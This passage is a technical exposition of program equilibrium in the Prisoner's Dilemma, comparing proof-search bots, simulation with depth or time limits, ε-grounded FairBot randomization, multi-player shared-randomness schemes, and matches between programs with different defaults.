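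DIMCID fails because defecting makes true the sentence it must prove in order to defect. CIMCIC avoids this because it must prove a conditional that begins "if CIMCIC cooperates", and cooperating does not automatically make that conditional true. The true mirror image of CIMCIC is a program that Duclaux and colleagues call DIMDID, for "Defect If My Defection Implies Defection". It defects if it finds a proof that "if DIMDID defects, then the opponent defects".

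DIMDID never defects against a cooperator, by the same argument that proves CIMCIC unexploitable, but with the actions swapped. Duclaux and colleagues find that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, as DIMCID was supposed to. For large budgets, however, two copies of DIMDID defect against each other, and so do DIMDID and CUPOD. Replacing the sentence "the opponent defects" with a conditional therefore does not solve CUPOD's self-play problem.

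### Simulation to a fixed depth

The result reverses when programs simulate each other. Suppose each program receives a number n along with its opponent's source code. If n is 0, the program plays its default. Otherwise, it runs the opponent with n - 1 and copies its move.

When A and B start with n = 3, A runs a copy of B with n = 2, which runs a copy of A with n = 1, which runs a copy of B with n = 0. This innermost B plays its default, and each program above it copies that action, up to the real A. If aₙ and bₙ are the actions of A and B at level n, then aₙ = bₙ₋₁ and bₙ = aₙ₋₁, where a₀ and b₀ are the defaults. If both programs default to cooperating, they cooperate at every depth and get 2 each, whereas if both default to defecting, they defect and get 0 each.

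| Analysis by two copies of a program | Payoffs if the default is to defect | Payoffs if the default is to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Proof search, large budget | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Proof search, very small budget | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Simulation to a fixed depth | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

With a large proof budget, the proof search succeeds in self-play, so the programs never use their default. Mutual simulation cannot succeed in this way, because a proof can refer to itself but a simulation has to run step by step until some program moves without running another simulation. When both programs only copy, the first to move plays its default. The default of a simulator that copies therefore determines how it treats its own copies.

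However, the opponent can see the depth limit and exploit it. A program that receives n = 2 in a match that starts at n = 3 can tell that it is being simulated. It can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real match, and the copying program then gets -1. Changing the default doesn't help, because the simulation returns an answer and the program never uses its default.

Replacing the number n with a stand-in opponent has the same weakness. The essay *A failed solution to open-source game theory* considers a program that runs its opponent against an unconditional cooperator and copies the result. This is a depth limit of one with a cooperative default. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other because each cooperates with the unconditional cooperator.

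The essay then gives a program that exploits the copying program. The exploiter runs its opponent with no source code as input. An unconditional cooperator ignores its input and cooperates, so the exploiter cooperates too. The copying program tries to run the missing source code and crashes, so the exploiter defects. The copying program therefore sees the exploiter cooperate in the test but gets -1 in the real match. The essay's general point is that an opponent can always tell a test with a naive program from the real game.

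Duclaux and colleagues find that OBot exploits the same copying program without any such trick. The copying program cooperates because OBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, while OBot defects because the copying program defects against unconditional defectors.

### Simulation under a clock

A program can avoid stand-ins by running its opponent on the program's own unaltered source code and stopping the simulation after a fixed time. BudgetBot, from the same essay, simulates its opponent for one second, copies the result if there is one, and defects if time runs out.

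What two such programs do depends on whose timer expires first. The following argument is a derivation from four assumptions, not a published theorem.

- Each program starts its timer and immediately begins to simulate its opponent. It copies the result if one arrives in time, and otherwise plays its default at once.
- Simulated programs run at full speed, and time spent in a simulation counts toward every timer that is already running.
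- Starting a simulation and returning a result each take a short but positive time.
- When a timer expires, everything running inside that simulation stops.

Suppose A and B both have a limit of 10,000 microseconds, and starting a simulation takes 50. The real A starts its timer at 0, the simulated B inside it starts its own at 50, the A inside that B starts at 100, and so on. The real A's timer expires at 10,000, before the simulated B's expires at 10,050, so A has no result and plays its default. The real B does the same. Two programs that cooperate by default therefore get 2 each, while two copies of BudgetBot, which defects by default, get 0 each. Changing BudgetBot's last line from defection to cooperation would be enough to make its copies cooperate.

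Now suppose that B's limit is 12,000 microseconds and A's is still 10,000. The real A again reaches its limit first and plays its default. The real B starts its timer at 0, and the A that it simulates starts at 50, reaches its limit at 10,050, and plays its default. B still has almost 2,000 microseconds to receive and copy that move, so both programs play A's default.

The program with the shorter time limit thus sets the outcome for both, whatever the other's default is. This happens only if the difference between the limits is larger than the time needed to start a simulation and return its result. If B's limit were 10,020, its timer would expire before the simulated A's timer, and each program would play its own default, as with equal limits.

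The second assumption matters too, because simulating a program usually takes longer than running it. If limits count a program's own steps and each simulated step takes ten of them, B can copy A's default only if B's limit is more than ten times A's. If A's limit is 1,000 steps and B's is 5,000, both programs would play their own defaults.

This gives the designer of a cooperative program a reason to choose a short limit, since simulators with longer limits will then copy its cooperation. But a program with a short limit has less time to catch defectors, and with a limit of zero it cooperates with everyone. A long limit slows cooperation, because two copies with equal limits always run until time is up, so with a limit of ten seconds they take ten seconds to cooperate.

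A reader's comment on *A failed solution to open-source game theory* suggests limiting simulations with a budget of computing steps, or "gas", instead of separate timers. Each program starts with an allotment and gives part of it to the opponent it simulates, which can do the same for a further simulation. Every simulated program has less gas than the program that runs it, so the innermost one runs out first. If it reserves enough to play its default, the programs simulating it still have gas left to copy that move, as with a depth limit.

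### A timeout bug in a 2014 tournament

The fourth assumption, that an expired timer stops everything inside it, depends on how the timers work. It failed in a 2014 tournament on the web forum LessWrong, where programs played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and could simulate each other before each move.

The program MirrorBot does whatever its opponent would do against MirrorBot, so two MirrorBots would simulate each other forever without a time limit. TrollBot simulates its opponent against MirrorBot, defects if the opponent cooperates there, and cooperates if the simulation times out. Another program, SMB, also simulates its opponent against MirrorBot and cooperates on a timeout. Each simulation had a limit of 10,000 microseconds.

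When TrollBot played SMB, it simulated SMB against MirrorBot. The simulated SMB then simulated MirrorBot against MirrorBot, which never ends. TrollBot's timer had started first, so it should have expired first and TrollBot should have cooperated, but it defected.

The tournament software signaled a timeout with an exception, a message that interrupts a running program. But the code around each simulation caught every exception, including those meant for an outer simulation.

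1. TrollBot's timer expired and sent an exception.
2. The code around the inner simulation, MirrorBot against MirrorBot, caught it and reported that this simulation had timed out.
3. The simulated SMB therefore cooperated, and it finished before its own timer could expire.
4. TrollBot received the result that SMB cooperates with MirrorBot, and defected.

SMB cooperated in the real match. With the payoffs used here, TrollBot got 3 and SMB got -1. If the timers had worked, both would have got 2. TrollBot received an answer after its time had run out, and that answer came from a default.

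In the terms of the derivation above, the bug turned a clock limit into something like a depth limit, because the innermost program timed out and its default was passed up the chain. This doesn't affect two copies of a copying program, which share a default, but it can change the outcome between programs with different defaults, because the result then depends on which program is innermost when the exception arrives. A participant who reported the bug proposed a fix but warned that race conditions would remain, so results could still depend on tiny differences in timing. This is hard to avoid with equal limits, because the outer and inner timers differ only by the time it takes to start a simulation.

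### Slow defectors

The main objection to cooperating by default is that any defector can exploit it by being slow. The defector reads the time limit in the program's source code, waits that long, and then defects. The program's simulation runs out of time, so the program cooperates and gets -1 while the defector gets 3.

Two copies of the program get 2 each, but a player who switches to the slow defector gains 1, so the pair is not a program equilibrium. Raising the limit doesn't help, because the opponent can read the new limit as well. Capping every program's running time in a tournament doesn't help either. The cooperative program uses its whole limit when it plays its own copy, so any cap that admits it also admits a defector that runs just as long. Sharing out gas has the same problem, because a defector can use more gas in the real match than it receives in a simulation.

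A partial reply is that the simulator still catches fast defectors. A program that just defects returns its answer almost at once, and the simulator copies it, so both get 0. An unconditional cooperator would get -1 against every defector, but the simulator loses only to those that outlast its limit. This protects it against opponents that were not designed with it in mind, but only weakly against a designer who has read its code, because adding a delay takes one line.

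Proof search is harder to fool in this way, because a slow program can still be easy to analyze. A program that counts to a trillion and then defects outlasts any simulator with a smaller step limit. But a short proof shows that it finishes counting and defects, so CUPOD with a budget of a billion characters would very likely find that proof and defect. An opponent can exploit CUPOD only if it defects and there is no short proof that it does. Duclaux and colleagues show that DUPOC does this at every budget, getting 3 from CUPOD each time.

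## The case for randomizing

A deterministic simulator always reaches its time limit against its own copy. If it defects at the limit, both copies defect, but if it cooperates, a program that runs slowly and then defects can exploit it. A random step can end most runs long before the limit, so the move at the limit matters much less.

Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot has such a step. It works as follows, where ε is a small probability such as 0.1.

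```
ε-grounded FairBot, given the source code of an opponent:
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run the opponent on the source code of ε-grounded FairBot
        and play the move that it returns
```

The program can make the random choice by reading random bits. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a version that cooperates outright if its first n bits are all 0, so ε is 1/2ⁿ. With three bits, ε is 1/8.

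### Why two copies halt and cooperate

Suppose players A and B both submit this program with ε = 0.1. A's program cooperates outright one time in ten. Otherwise it runs B's program, which cooperates outright one time in ten and otherwise runs A's program, and so on. The chance that this chain lasts more than n calls is (1 - ε)ⁿ, which is 35% for 10 calls, 0.5% for 50 and 0.003% for 100. An endless chain is conceivable, but its probability is zero.

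A call can end the chain only by cooperating outright. Every program above it copies that move, including the real A, so A cooperates however long the chain is. The same argument applies to B's program, which runs a separate chain with its own random bits, so both players always get 2.

An equation gives the same answer. Let x be the probability that the bot cooperates with its copy. It cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise does what its copy does, so

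> x = ε + (1 - ε)x.

If ε is greater than 0, the only solution is x = 1. If the program instead defects outright with probability ε, the equation becomes x = (1 - ε)x, whose only solution is x = 0, so two copies of it always defect. If ε is 0, either equation becomes x = x, which every value of x solves, and the programs loop forever.

The outright move thus determines what two copies do against each other, just as the default does for programs that simulate to a fixed depth. Unlike those programs, the ε-grounded FairBot runs its opponent on the same source code that the opponent receives in the real match, so the opponent cannot detect whether it is in a simulation.

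The average chain has 1/ε calls, just as it takes six throws on average to roll a six. With ε = 0.1, that is ten calls for each player. In *49*, a podcast interview with Oesterheld, Filan (2026) objects that the back-and-forth is wasteful, especially for small ε, since a proof that two DUPOCs cooperate does not get longer in this way. Oesterheld mostly agrees and suggests that a program could analyze the match before running it, as an optimizing compiler does. A compiler that recognized two ε-grounded FairBots could skip the simulation, because every chain between them ends in cooperation.

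Running time can also grow much faster than the number of calls. Suppose each program interprets its opponent's code step by step, and each level of interpretation makes everything inside it s times slower. The running time of a chain of n calls then grows like s^n, and its average is finite only if s(1 - ε) < 1. With ε = 0.1, even a twofold slowdown makes the average infinite, although the program still halts with probability 1. Programs that can call each other as ordinary functions avoid this compounding slowdown.

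### How large ε may be

A larger ε shortens the chains, but it also makes the bot cooperate more often with defectors. Against a program that always defects, the bot cooperates with probability ε and gets S, and otherwise gets P, so on average it loses ε(P - S) compared with always defecting. With ε = 0.1 and the running payoffs, the bot averages -0.1 and the defector 0.3, so the bot is not strictly unexploitable.

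If ε is too large, defecting against the bot becomes profitable. Let c be the probability that the opponent cooperates with the bot. The bot's simulation returns cooperation with the same probability, so the bot cooperates with probability

> b = ε + (1 - ε)c.

The simulation and the real match use separate random bits, which makes the two real moves independent. The opponent's average payoff is therefore

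> V(c) = c[bR + (1 - b)S] + (1 - c)[bT + (1 - b)P].

With the payoffs from the running example, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3, so V(c) is 3b - c, or 3ε + (2 - 3ε)c. An opponent that always cooperates gets 2, and one that always defects gets 3ε, so full cooperation is a best response as long as ε is at most 2/3.

For other payoffs, V(c) may not be linear, but checking two deviations is still enough. The difference V(1) - V(c) is at most quadratic in c and equals zero at c = 1, so it is (1 - c) times a linear expression. If that expression is nonnegative at both c = 0 and c = 1, it is nonnegative everywhere in between.

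- At c = 0 the opponent always defects. It gets T with probability ε and P otherwise, and this is no better than R if ε ≤ (R - P)/(T - P).
- Near c = 1 the opponent defects with some tiny probability δ. It gains δ(T - R) by doing so. The bot sees a defection in its own simulation with probability (1 - ε)δ and then defects, which costs the opponent R - S. The deviation doesn't pay if ε ≤ 1 - (T - R)/(R - S).

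Cooperation is a best response if ε is at most the smaller of these two limits. Both are 2/3 for the running payoffs. Oesterheld's 2022 note gives the same figure for the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, which are the running payoffs plus 1. It also states that the two players may use different values of ε and that only one needs a value above zero. If only one player randomizes, the chain passes through that player's program at every second call, so it still ends.

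For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are common in the literature, the limits on ε are 1/2 for constant defection and 1/3 for rare defection. Suppose a designer checks only the limit for constant defection and chooses ε = 0.4. A program that always defects averages 2.6, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. But a program that cooperates five times out of six averages about 3.02, while the bot's average falls from 3 to 2.68.

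The limit on ε for rare defection is above zero only if 2R is greater than T + S, that is, if steady cooperation gives a higher average payoff than taking turns exploiting each other. If T were 6 and the other payoffs in the running example stayed the same, a rare defection would gain 4 and lose at most 3, so no ε would work. Slow interpretation can also rule out every ε. With a threefold slowdown at each level, the average running time is finite only if ε is above 2/3, but the payoffs in the running example allow at most 2/3.

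How the bot adds its generosity also matters. The essay *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes a bot that estimates the probability that its opponent cooperates, then cooperates with that probability plus ε, and notes that this bot is not a best response to itself. With ε = 0.1, an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time gets full cooperation, so it averages 3 × 1 - 0.9 = 2.1, more than the 2 it would get by always cooperating. The ε-grounded FairBot would cooperate with that opponent only 91% of the time, giving it an average of 1.83.

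### Tit for tat inside one match

Oesterheld likens his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The program's outright cooperation corresponds to the first round, and the simulated move to the opponent's previous move. Each call ends the chain with probability ε, so the corresponding repeated game ends after each round with probability ε.

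The limits on ε reappear in that game. A player who defects once against tit for tat gains T - R now and loses R - S in the next round if there is one. The chance of a next round is 1 - ε, so the player gains nothing overall if T - R ≤ (1 - ε)(R - S), which is the limit for rare defection. A player who always defects gets T once and then P until the game stops. Averaged over a game of 1/ε rounds, this is εT + (1 - ε)P, the same payoff as in the program game.

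Oesterheld proves that a program built in this way from a repeated-game strategy inherits the strategy's properties, including how far an opponent can exploit it, as he explains to Filan. Tit for tat loses P - S to a permanent defector in the first round and nothing afterwards. Averaged over 1/ε rounds, that is a loss of ε(P - S) per round, which equals the bot's average loss.

The bot also resembles generous tit for tat, which forgives a defection with some probability g. Against an opponent that cooperates with probability c in every round, generous tit for tat cooperates with probability c + g(1 - c), which is the formula for b with g in place of ε. Cooperating outright changes the bot's move only when a simulation would have returned a defection, so in effect the bot forgives defections with probability ε. Molander (1985) and Nowak and Sigmund (1992) found a limit on forgiveness of the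 same form, the smaller of 1 - (T - R)/(R - S) and (R - P)/(T - P).

They were interested in players who make mistakes, since two strict tit-for-tat players can get stuck in retaliation after a single slip. Mistakes are also a reason to choose a larger ε in a program. If one simulation in a hundred returned the wrong move, two copies of the bot would cooperate about 92% of the time with ε = 0.1 and about 98% with ε = 0.3, because a larger ε shortens the chain of simulations and leaves fewer chances for an error.

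### Randomizing before the match

A player can also choose at random which deterministic program to submit. Oesterheld describes such a scheme to Filan. The level 0 program always cooperates. The level 1 program runs its opponent against level 0 and copies the result, level 2 runs its opponent against level 1, and so on. The player picks a level at random and submits the program at that level.

An opponent can exploit level 1 alone by recognizing the test, as *A failed solution to open-source game theory* shows. Choosing the level at random removes this advantage, because every program used as a test may also be the real opponent.

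Suppose the player submits level n with probability ε(1 - ε)ⁿ and ε is 0.1. An opponent that defects only against level 0 gains 1 when it faces level 0, which happens in 10% of matches. It loses 3 when it faces level 1, which happens in 9% of matches, because level 1 copies the defection. Its average payoff falls by 0.17. The opponent's moves against successive levels are like its moves in successive rounds against tit for tat, so the limits on ε are the same as before.

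Oesterheld uses the scheme to answer a complaint by Filan, who thinks it sad that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could get a payoff of 3 by defecting. If that program might be level 0 of such a scheme, defecting against it can lower FairBot's payoff, because a higher level may be running the test. Oesterheld grants that this depends on who wrote the opponent. An unconditional cooperator in a casual tournament was more likely written by someone who gave the game little thought.

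### The deadline remains

A chain that ends with probability 1 can still be of any length, so a real contest needs a deadline, and the program needs a move to play if it reaches that deadline. Oesterheld (2022) assumes either that programs are certain to halt or that a program that never halts is assigned a default move, such as defection. Waiting can't confirm that a program will never halt, so in practice the default move has to be assigned after a time limit.

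Suppose two copies with ε = 0.1 each stop their chain if it has not ended after 20 calls. The chain lasts that long with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. When it does, the real program reaches its limit first, as with two equal clocks, and plays the deadline move itself.

If the deadline move is to cooperate, the copies still cooperate in every match and get 2 each. If it is to defect, each copy independently defects in 12% of matches. Both cooperate in 77% of matches, exactly one does in 21%, and both defect in a little over 1%. Each copy gets 1.76 on average.

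The ranking changes against a defector that uses up the limit before it moves. A bot that cooperates at the deadline always cooperates with this slow defector, while one that defects at the deadline cooperates only when it does so outright.

| Move at the deadline | Average payoff against a copy | Against a fast defector | Against a slow defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | -0.1 | -1 |
| Defect | 1.76 | -0.1 | -0.1 |

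Defecting at the deadline loses 0.24 per match between copies, and a longer limit reduces that loss quickly. A limit of 44 calls cuts off fewer than 1% of chains, and a limit of 66 cuts off fewer than 0.1%. A longer limit does not protect a bot that cooperates at the deadline from slow defectors. Raising ε also reduces the number of interrupted chains, but the bot then loses more to every defector. With a limit of 20 calls, interrupting fewer than 1% of chains requires an ε of about 0.21, which doubles the loss to defectors.

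The main practical argument for the random step is that it reduces the loss from defecting at the deadline. If a deterministic simulator defects at the deadline, it loses everything it could gain by cooperating with its copy, while the randomized version loses only a small part of that gain.

Strictly speaking, neither version is a program equilibrium. If both players' programs defect at the deadline, either player could gain 0.24 by switching to a program that always cooperates, because that program answers at once and so never triggers a cutoff. No switch gains more, since the bot never gives any opponent an average payoff above 2. If both programs cooperate at the deadline, a player can gain 1 by switching to the slow defector.

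### Proofs about random opponents

Proof search can handle randomness too. Critch and colleagues define PDUPOC(k, q), a probabilistic version of DUPOC that searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q; otherwise it defects.

They prove that when k is large and q is at least 0.5, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q - 1. The proof applies the DUPOC argument to the sentence "PDUPOC(k, q) cooperates with its copy with probability at least q". A short enough proof of this sentence would make it true, so for every large k each copy cooperates with probability q.

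Two copies that each cooperate with probability q will both cooperate with probability at least 2q - 1, however their random numbers are related. Each copy defects with probability 1 - q, so the chance that at least one defects is at most 2(1 - q). If the random numbers are independent, the probability of mutual cooperation is q². Independence hardly matters at q = 0.9, where the bound is 0.8 and q² is 0.81, but it matters more at q = 0.5, where the bound is 0 and q² is 0.25.

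Critch and colleagues offer PDUPOC as evidence that their results do not depend on the rigidity of logic. It is good evidence for that, but the randomness does not help the program itself. Two copies with q = 0.9 average 1.8 each, while two DUPOCs get 2 each. PDUPOC's search is finite, so it doesn't need a random step to stop an endless chain, and it still defects by default when the search fails.

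PDUPOC is also less tolerant of mismatched parameters than the ε-grounded FairBot. Suppose a PDUPOC with q = 0.9 meets one with q = 0.8. The second never cooperates with probability above 0.8, so a sound proof system cannot prove that it cooperates with probability at least 0.9. The first therefore defects, the second can find no proof that the first cooperates, and both get 0. Two ε-grounded FairBots with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 cooperate every time.

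### Three or more players

With three players, the obvious extension is to simulate both opponents and cooperate if both do. The chain then becomes a tree, because each call that doesn't cooperate outright starts two more. Each call starts 2(1 - ε) new calls on average, which is more than 1 unless ε is at least 1/2. Let h be the probability that the tree eventually stops. Either the first call cooperates outright or both of its simulations must stop, so h = ε + (1 - ε)h². With ε = 0.1, the relevant solution is h = 1/9, so eight runs out of nine never end. Setting ε above 1/2 would stop the tree, but the bot would then cooperate without simulating anyone more than half the time.

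The program could simulate one opponent chosen at random, but Cooper and colleagues give a game in which this fails. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can cooperate, which changes no payoff, or punish player 2 or 3 by moving 3 from that player to the other.

If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. If only player 2 defects, player 2 gets 11. If player 1 punishes player 2 by defecting too, player 2 still gets 8. Player 2 gets less than 6 only if player 3 also defects, which lowers the payoff to 5, so both of the other players must punish player 2 to deter it. Now suppose player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection. Player 2 may have defected first, or may be punishing player 3 for an earlier defection, so player 1 cannot tell which of them to punish.

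Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting the programs read one shared sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Their program works in four steps.

1. It counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. Call this count T. If ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.42, 0.77, 0.31, 0.05, then T is 3.
2. If T is 0, it plays its opening move.
3. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same sequence with the first number removed, then with the first two removed, and so on up to T. A copy in these runs finds a count of T - 1, T - 2 and so on down to 0.
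4. It treats the results as the history of a repeated game and chooses its move from that history.

All branches of the tree stop at the same number in the sequence, so the tree is never deeper than T. A simulated program cannot determine how many numbers its caller has removed, so it cannot detect that it is being simulated. In the three-player game, player 1 now sees the whole history and can identify who defected first.

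The full history also allows strategies that the original bot cannot imitate. Filan mentions grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection, and a strategy that repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected. Both require a program to see more than the opponent's last move.

The method still halts if the programs use different values of ε, but it no longer matches a repeated game. It can also be very slow. With three players and T = 10, the procedure as written starts 4¹⁰ calls, about a million, but only about 30 of them are distinct. Storing results where all calls can reuse them would avoid nearly all the work.

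Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for programs with shared randomness. In equilibrium, these programs can reach any combination of payoffs that the game allows, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold that player down to. In the example game, player 2 can always secure 5 and player 1 can always secure 0, so payoffs of 6 each qualify.

This approach requires the players to agree on one source of random numbers and on how to read it, though Filan points out that the world has many public sources. The programs must also punish each other for using private randomness, so when a simulated program reads its private random numbers, the simulator records a special mark in place of its move. Filan objects that private randomness can be harmless. Oesterheld agrees that the rule may be too strict in some games, but he defends it for cases such as a thief who picks a target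 at random so that nobody can guard the right one.

Without a shared sequence, each program feeds its own random numbers to the programs it simulates. The players then simulate different histories, and one may punish a third player, Alice, while the other has simulated only cooperation. Suppose both must punish Alice to deter her, each simulates her once, and she defects 10% of the time. Each player's simulation shows her defecting in 10% of matches, but both simulations show it in only 1%.

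This doesn't matter if every payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move, as in the three-player example and in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the running payoffs. Average payoffs then depend on how often each player makes each move, not on whether the moves coincide. For such games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem without shared randomness. For games in general, they prove that simulation-based programs without shared randomness cannot reach every payoff that programs comparing source code can. They leave open exactly which payoffs these simulation-based programs can reach.

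## What happens when programs with different defaults meet

The self-play results for DUPOC, CUPOD and the ε-grounded FairBot assume that both players chose the same design. Designers who work separately may choose programs with different defaults. In the simplest example, DUPOC(k) plays against CUPOD(k). DUPOC defects unless it can prove that CUPOD cooperates, while CUPOD cooperates unless it can prove that DUPOC defects.

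### DUPOC against CUPOD

DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, which rules out one of the four outcomes. That leaves three:

- Both cooperate. DUPOC has proved that CUPOD cooperates, although CUPOD does so only because its own search failed.
- Both defect. CUPOD has proved that DUPOC defects, although DUPOC does so only because its own search failed.
- DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Both searches have failed, and both programs play their defaults.

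Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that for large k DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, so DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets -1. The bounded Löb theorem settles self-play but doesn't help here. It would apply if the proof system could show that a proof of CUPOD's cooperation makes CUPOD cooperate. Such a proof makes DUPOC cooperate, but CUPOD then cooperates only if there is no equally short proof of the false claim that DUPOC defects. A sound system has no such proof, but proofs in the system cannot simply assume that it is sound.

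Critch and colleagues found a gap in a seemingly more promising argument from symmetry, that the two programs should play opposite actions because they are mirror images. Swapping C and D in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker. For example, if a proof system represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, a proof that a program returns 0 might be a little shorter than the matching proof that its mirror image returns 1. One search could then succeed while the other failed.

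Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building a proof system that treats the two actions alike. They call their argument transposition.

1. The system is Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each action. A new axiom states that one symbol equals 0 and the other equals 1, without fixing which is which. The same axiom with the symbols exchanged is also in the system.
2. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a valid proof therefore gives a valid proof of the same length, the fact that also links the two programs' self-play. The logical steps don't depend on the symbols, the axioms of Peano Arithmetic don't contain them, and the new axiom turns into its mirror image, which is also an axiom.
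3. The exchange turns DUPOC(k) into CUPOD(k) and vice versa. It also turns "CUPOD(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)", the sentence DUPOC tries to prove, into "DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k)", the sentence CUPOD tries to prove. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, which is impossible because DUPOC is unexploitable. Both searches therefore fail, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

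The third step has a technical difficulty, because a sentence of arithmetic can refer to a program only by a number, and exchanging the action symbols does not change a plain number. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name each program by an expression that contains the action symbols. The expression starts from a code number shared by the program and its mirror image, and fills in the two actions in a particular order. Exchanging the symbols reverses that order, which produces the name of the mirror image.

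The result holds for every k, so raising both budgets from a thousand characters to a trillion does not change it. The theorem covers only this proof system, though, and the conjecture would need another proof in a system that treats the two actions differently.

Both programs make a mistake in this match. CUPOD cooperates by default with a defector, and DUPOC defects by default against a cooperator. Neither mistake comes from faulty reasoning, because the statement each program tries to prove is true but has no proof of at most k characters.

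The same argument applies to any program and its mirror image, so CIMCIC defects against DIMDID and gets 3. It does not apply to CIMCIC against CUPOD, which are not mirror images. Critch and colleagues could rule out only one outcome, in which CUPOD defects while CIMCIC cooperates, and Duclaux and colleagues could not narrow this down further. They did show that DUPOC and DIMCID defect against each other when k is large, because DIMCID then defects against everyone.

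### Why cooperation by default is hard to verify

A proof of cooperation has to establish different things when DUPOC plays its copy and when it plays CUPOD. A DUPOC cooperates because its search for a proof succeeded. To prove that the search succeeds, it is enough to write out the proof it finds and check it. The work required depends on the length of that one proof, which may be far below the budget.

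CUPOD cooperates because its search for a proof failed. To prove that the search fails, one must show that no string of up to k characters is such a proof. Checking the strings one at a time takes a proof whose length grows exponentially with k. People can usually argue instead that the sentence CUPOD tried to prove is false, and that sound systems don't prove false sentences. A program that uses the same proof system can't use this argument as easily, because it would have to prove that its own system is consistent, or free of contradictions. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

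The proof system can prove a limited version of its own consistency. For any fixed n, the sentence "no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction" has a proof, and the length of that proof matters to a program with a budget.

Certifying that a search failed can take more characters than the search allowed. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that does the opposite of whatever it proves about itself.

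```
AntiBot(k), given the source code of an opponent:
    if there is a proof of at most k characters that
            AntiBot(k) defects against AntiBot(k):
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

Suppose AntiBot(k) finds a proof that it defects against its copy. It then cooperates, so a sound system has proved something false, which is impossible. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot(k) defects against its copy.

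When a search with budget k fails, there is not always a proof of at most k characters showing what the program does as a result. AntiBot, for example, defects against its copy after its search fails, but no proof of at most k characters shows that it does so.

Short proofs can nevertheless show that some proof searches fail, which matters when DUPOC and CUPOD have different budgets. The following argument is a derivation, not a published theorem. Let DUPOC have budget K and CUPOD have budget k, where K is at least 2ᵏ. CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC(K) defects. That sentence contains the number K, which has more than k binary digits, and in the system of Duclaux and colleagues a proof is never shorter than the sentence it proves. Any such proof would exceed CUPOD's budget, so CUPOD finds nothing and cooperates.

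DUPOC can prove this without checking any strings. It needs a general proof that no proof is shorter than the sentence it proves, and a calculation showing that this particular sentence is too long for CUPOD's budget. The argument's length grows only with the number of digits in K, so it fits into K characters once K is large. DUPOC then cooperates too, and both programs get 2. If CUPOD has the larger budget instead, the same argument applies with the actions swapped. DUPOC cannot write down its sentence, so it defects. CUPOD proves this and defects too, and both get 0.

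When the budgets are this far apart, the program with the smaller budget determines the outcome for both, as with simulators whose time limits differ. When the budgets are equal, neither program can prove that the other will play its default, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. The derivation uses a very large gap, with k = 100 requiring a K of about 10³⁰. A smaller gap may well be enough, but how small depends on the length of failure certificates.

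### A match that depends on an open problem

Nobody has settled the cases that fall between failures that are easy to certify and AntiBot's failure, which no proof within the budget can certify. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate these cases with CupodTrollBot(k), which searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent's text is exactly that of CUPOD(k). It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

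When CupodTrollBot plays DUPOC(k), the sentence it tries to prove is false, which anyone can see by comparing the two texts. A sound system cannot prove a false sentence, so CupodTrollBot cooperates at every budget. But to cooperate, DUPOC(k) needs a proof of at most k characters that CupodTrollBot cooperates.

CupodTrollBot cooperates because its search finds no proof that the two texts are the same. DUPOC can easily prove that the texts differ, but concluding from this that there is no short proof that they are the same also requires knowing that the system does not prove both a sentence and its negation.

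A proof system can derive any sentence from a contradiction in a few more lines. So if the system could prove a contradiction in slightly fewer than k characters, it could also prove in at most k characters that DUPOC(k) is CUPOD(k), and CupodTrollBot would defect. This means that if DUPOC(k) finds a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates, the system can extend it by a few lines to prove, in about k characters, its own consistency for proofs of up to about k characters.

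Duclaux and colleagues call the question of whether it can do that the bounded consistency problem. Friedman and Pudlák showed that a proof of consistency up to n characters needs at least n^ε characters, for some fixed ε greater than 0 (unrelated to FairBot's ε). This lower bound doesn't rule out a proof that fits the budget. If the exponent were 1/2, for example, a proof of consistency up to 10¹² characters would need at least 10⁶ characters, far below a budget of 10¹². Checking every string one by one does prove the sentence, but that proof takes exponentially many characters. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether a proof of about n characters exists.

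For large k, if the certificate fits, DUPOC finds it and both programs get 2. If it doesn't fit, DUPOC defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets -1.

CupodTrollBot's designer could avoid the problem by having the program compare the two texts directly, as Tennenholtz's exact-copy program does. The comparison always finishes, and a proof can follow each step, so with a large budget DUPOC would prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates. The difficulty comes from using a failed proof search as a test, even when a simple comparison could answer the question.

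The problem also arises with opponents that are not contrived. DBot plays the opposite of what its opponent does against a defector, so it cooperates with DUPOC. But DUPOC defects against a defector only because it searches for a proof that the defector cooperates and finds none. To prove that DBot cooperates, DUPOC must therefore prove, within its own search budget, that this search fails. By contrast, DUPOC cooperates with the program that runs its opponent against an unconditional cooperator and copies the result, because DUPOC's search succeeds in that simulation and a successful search is easy to prove.

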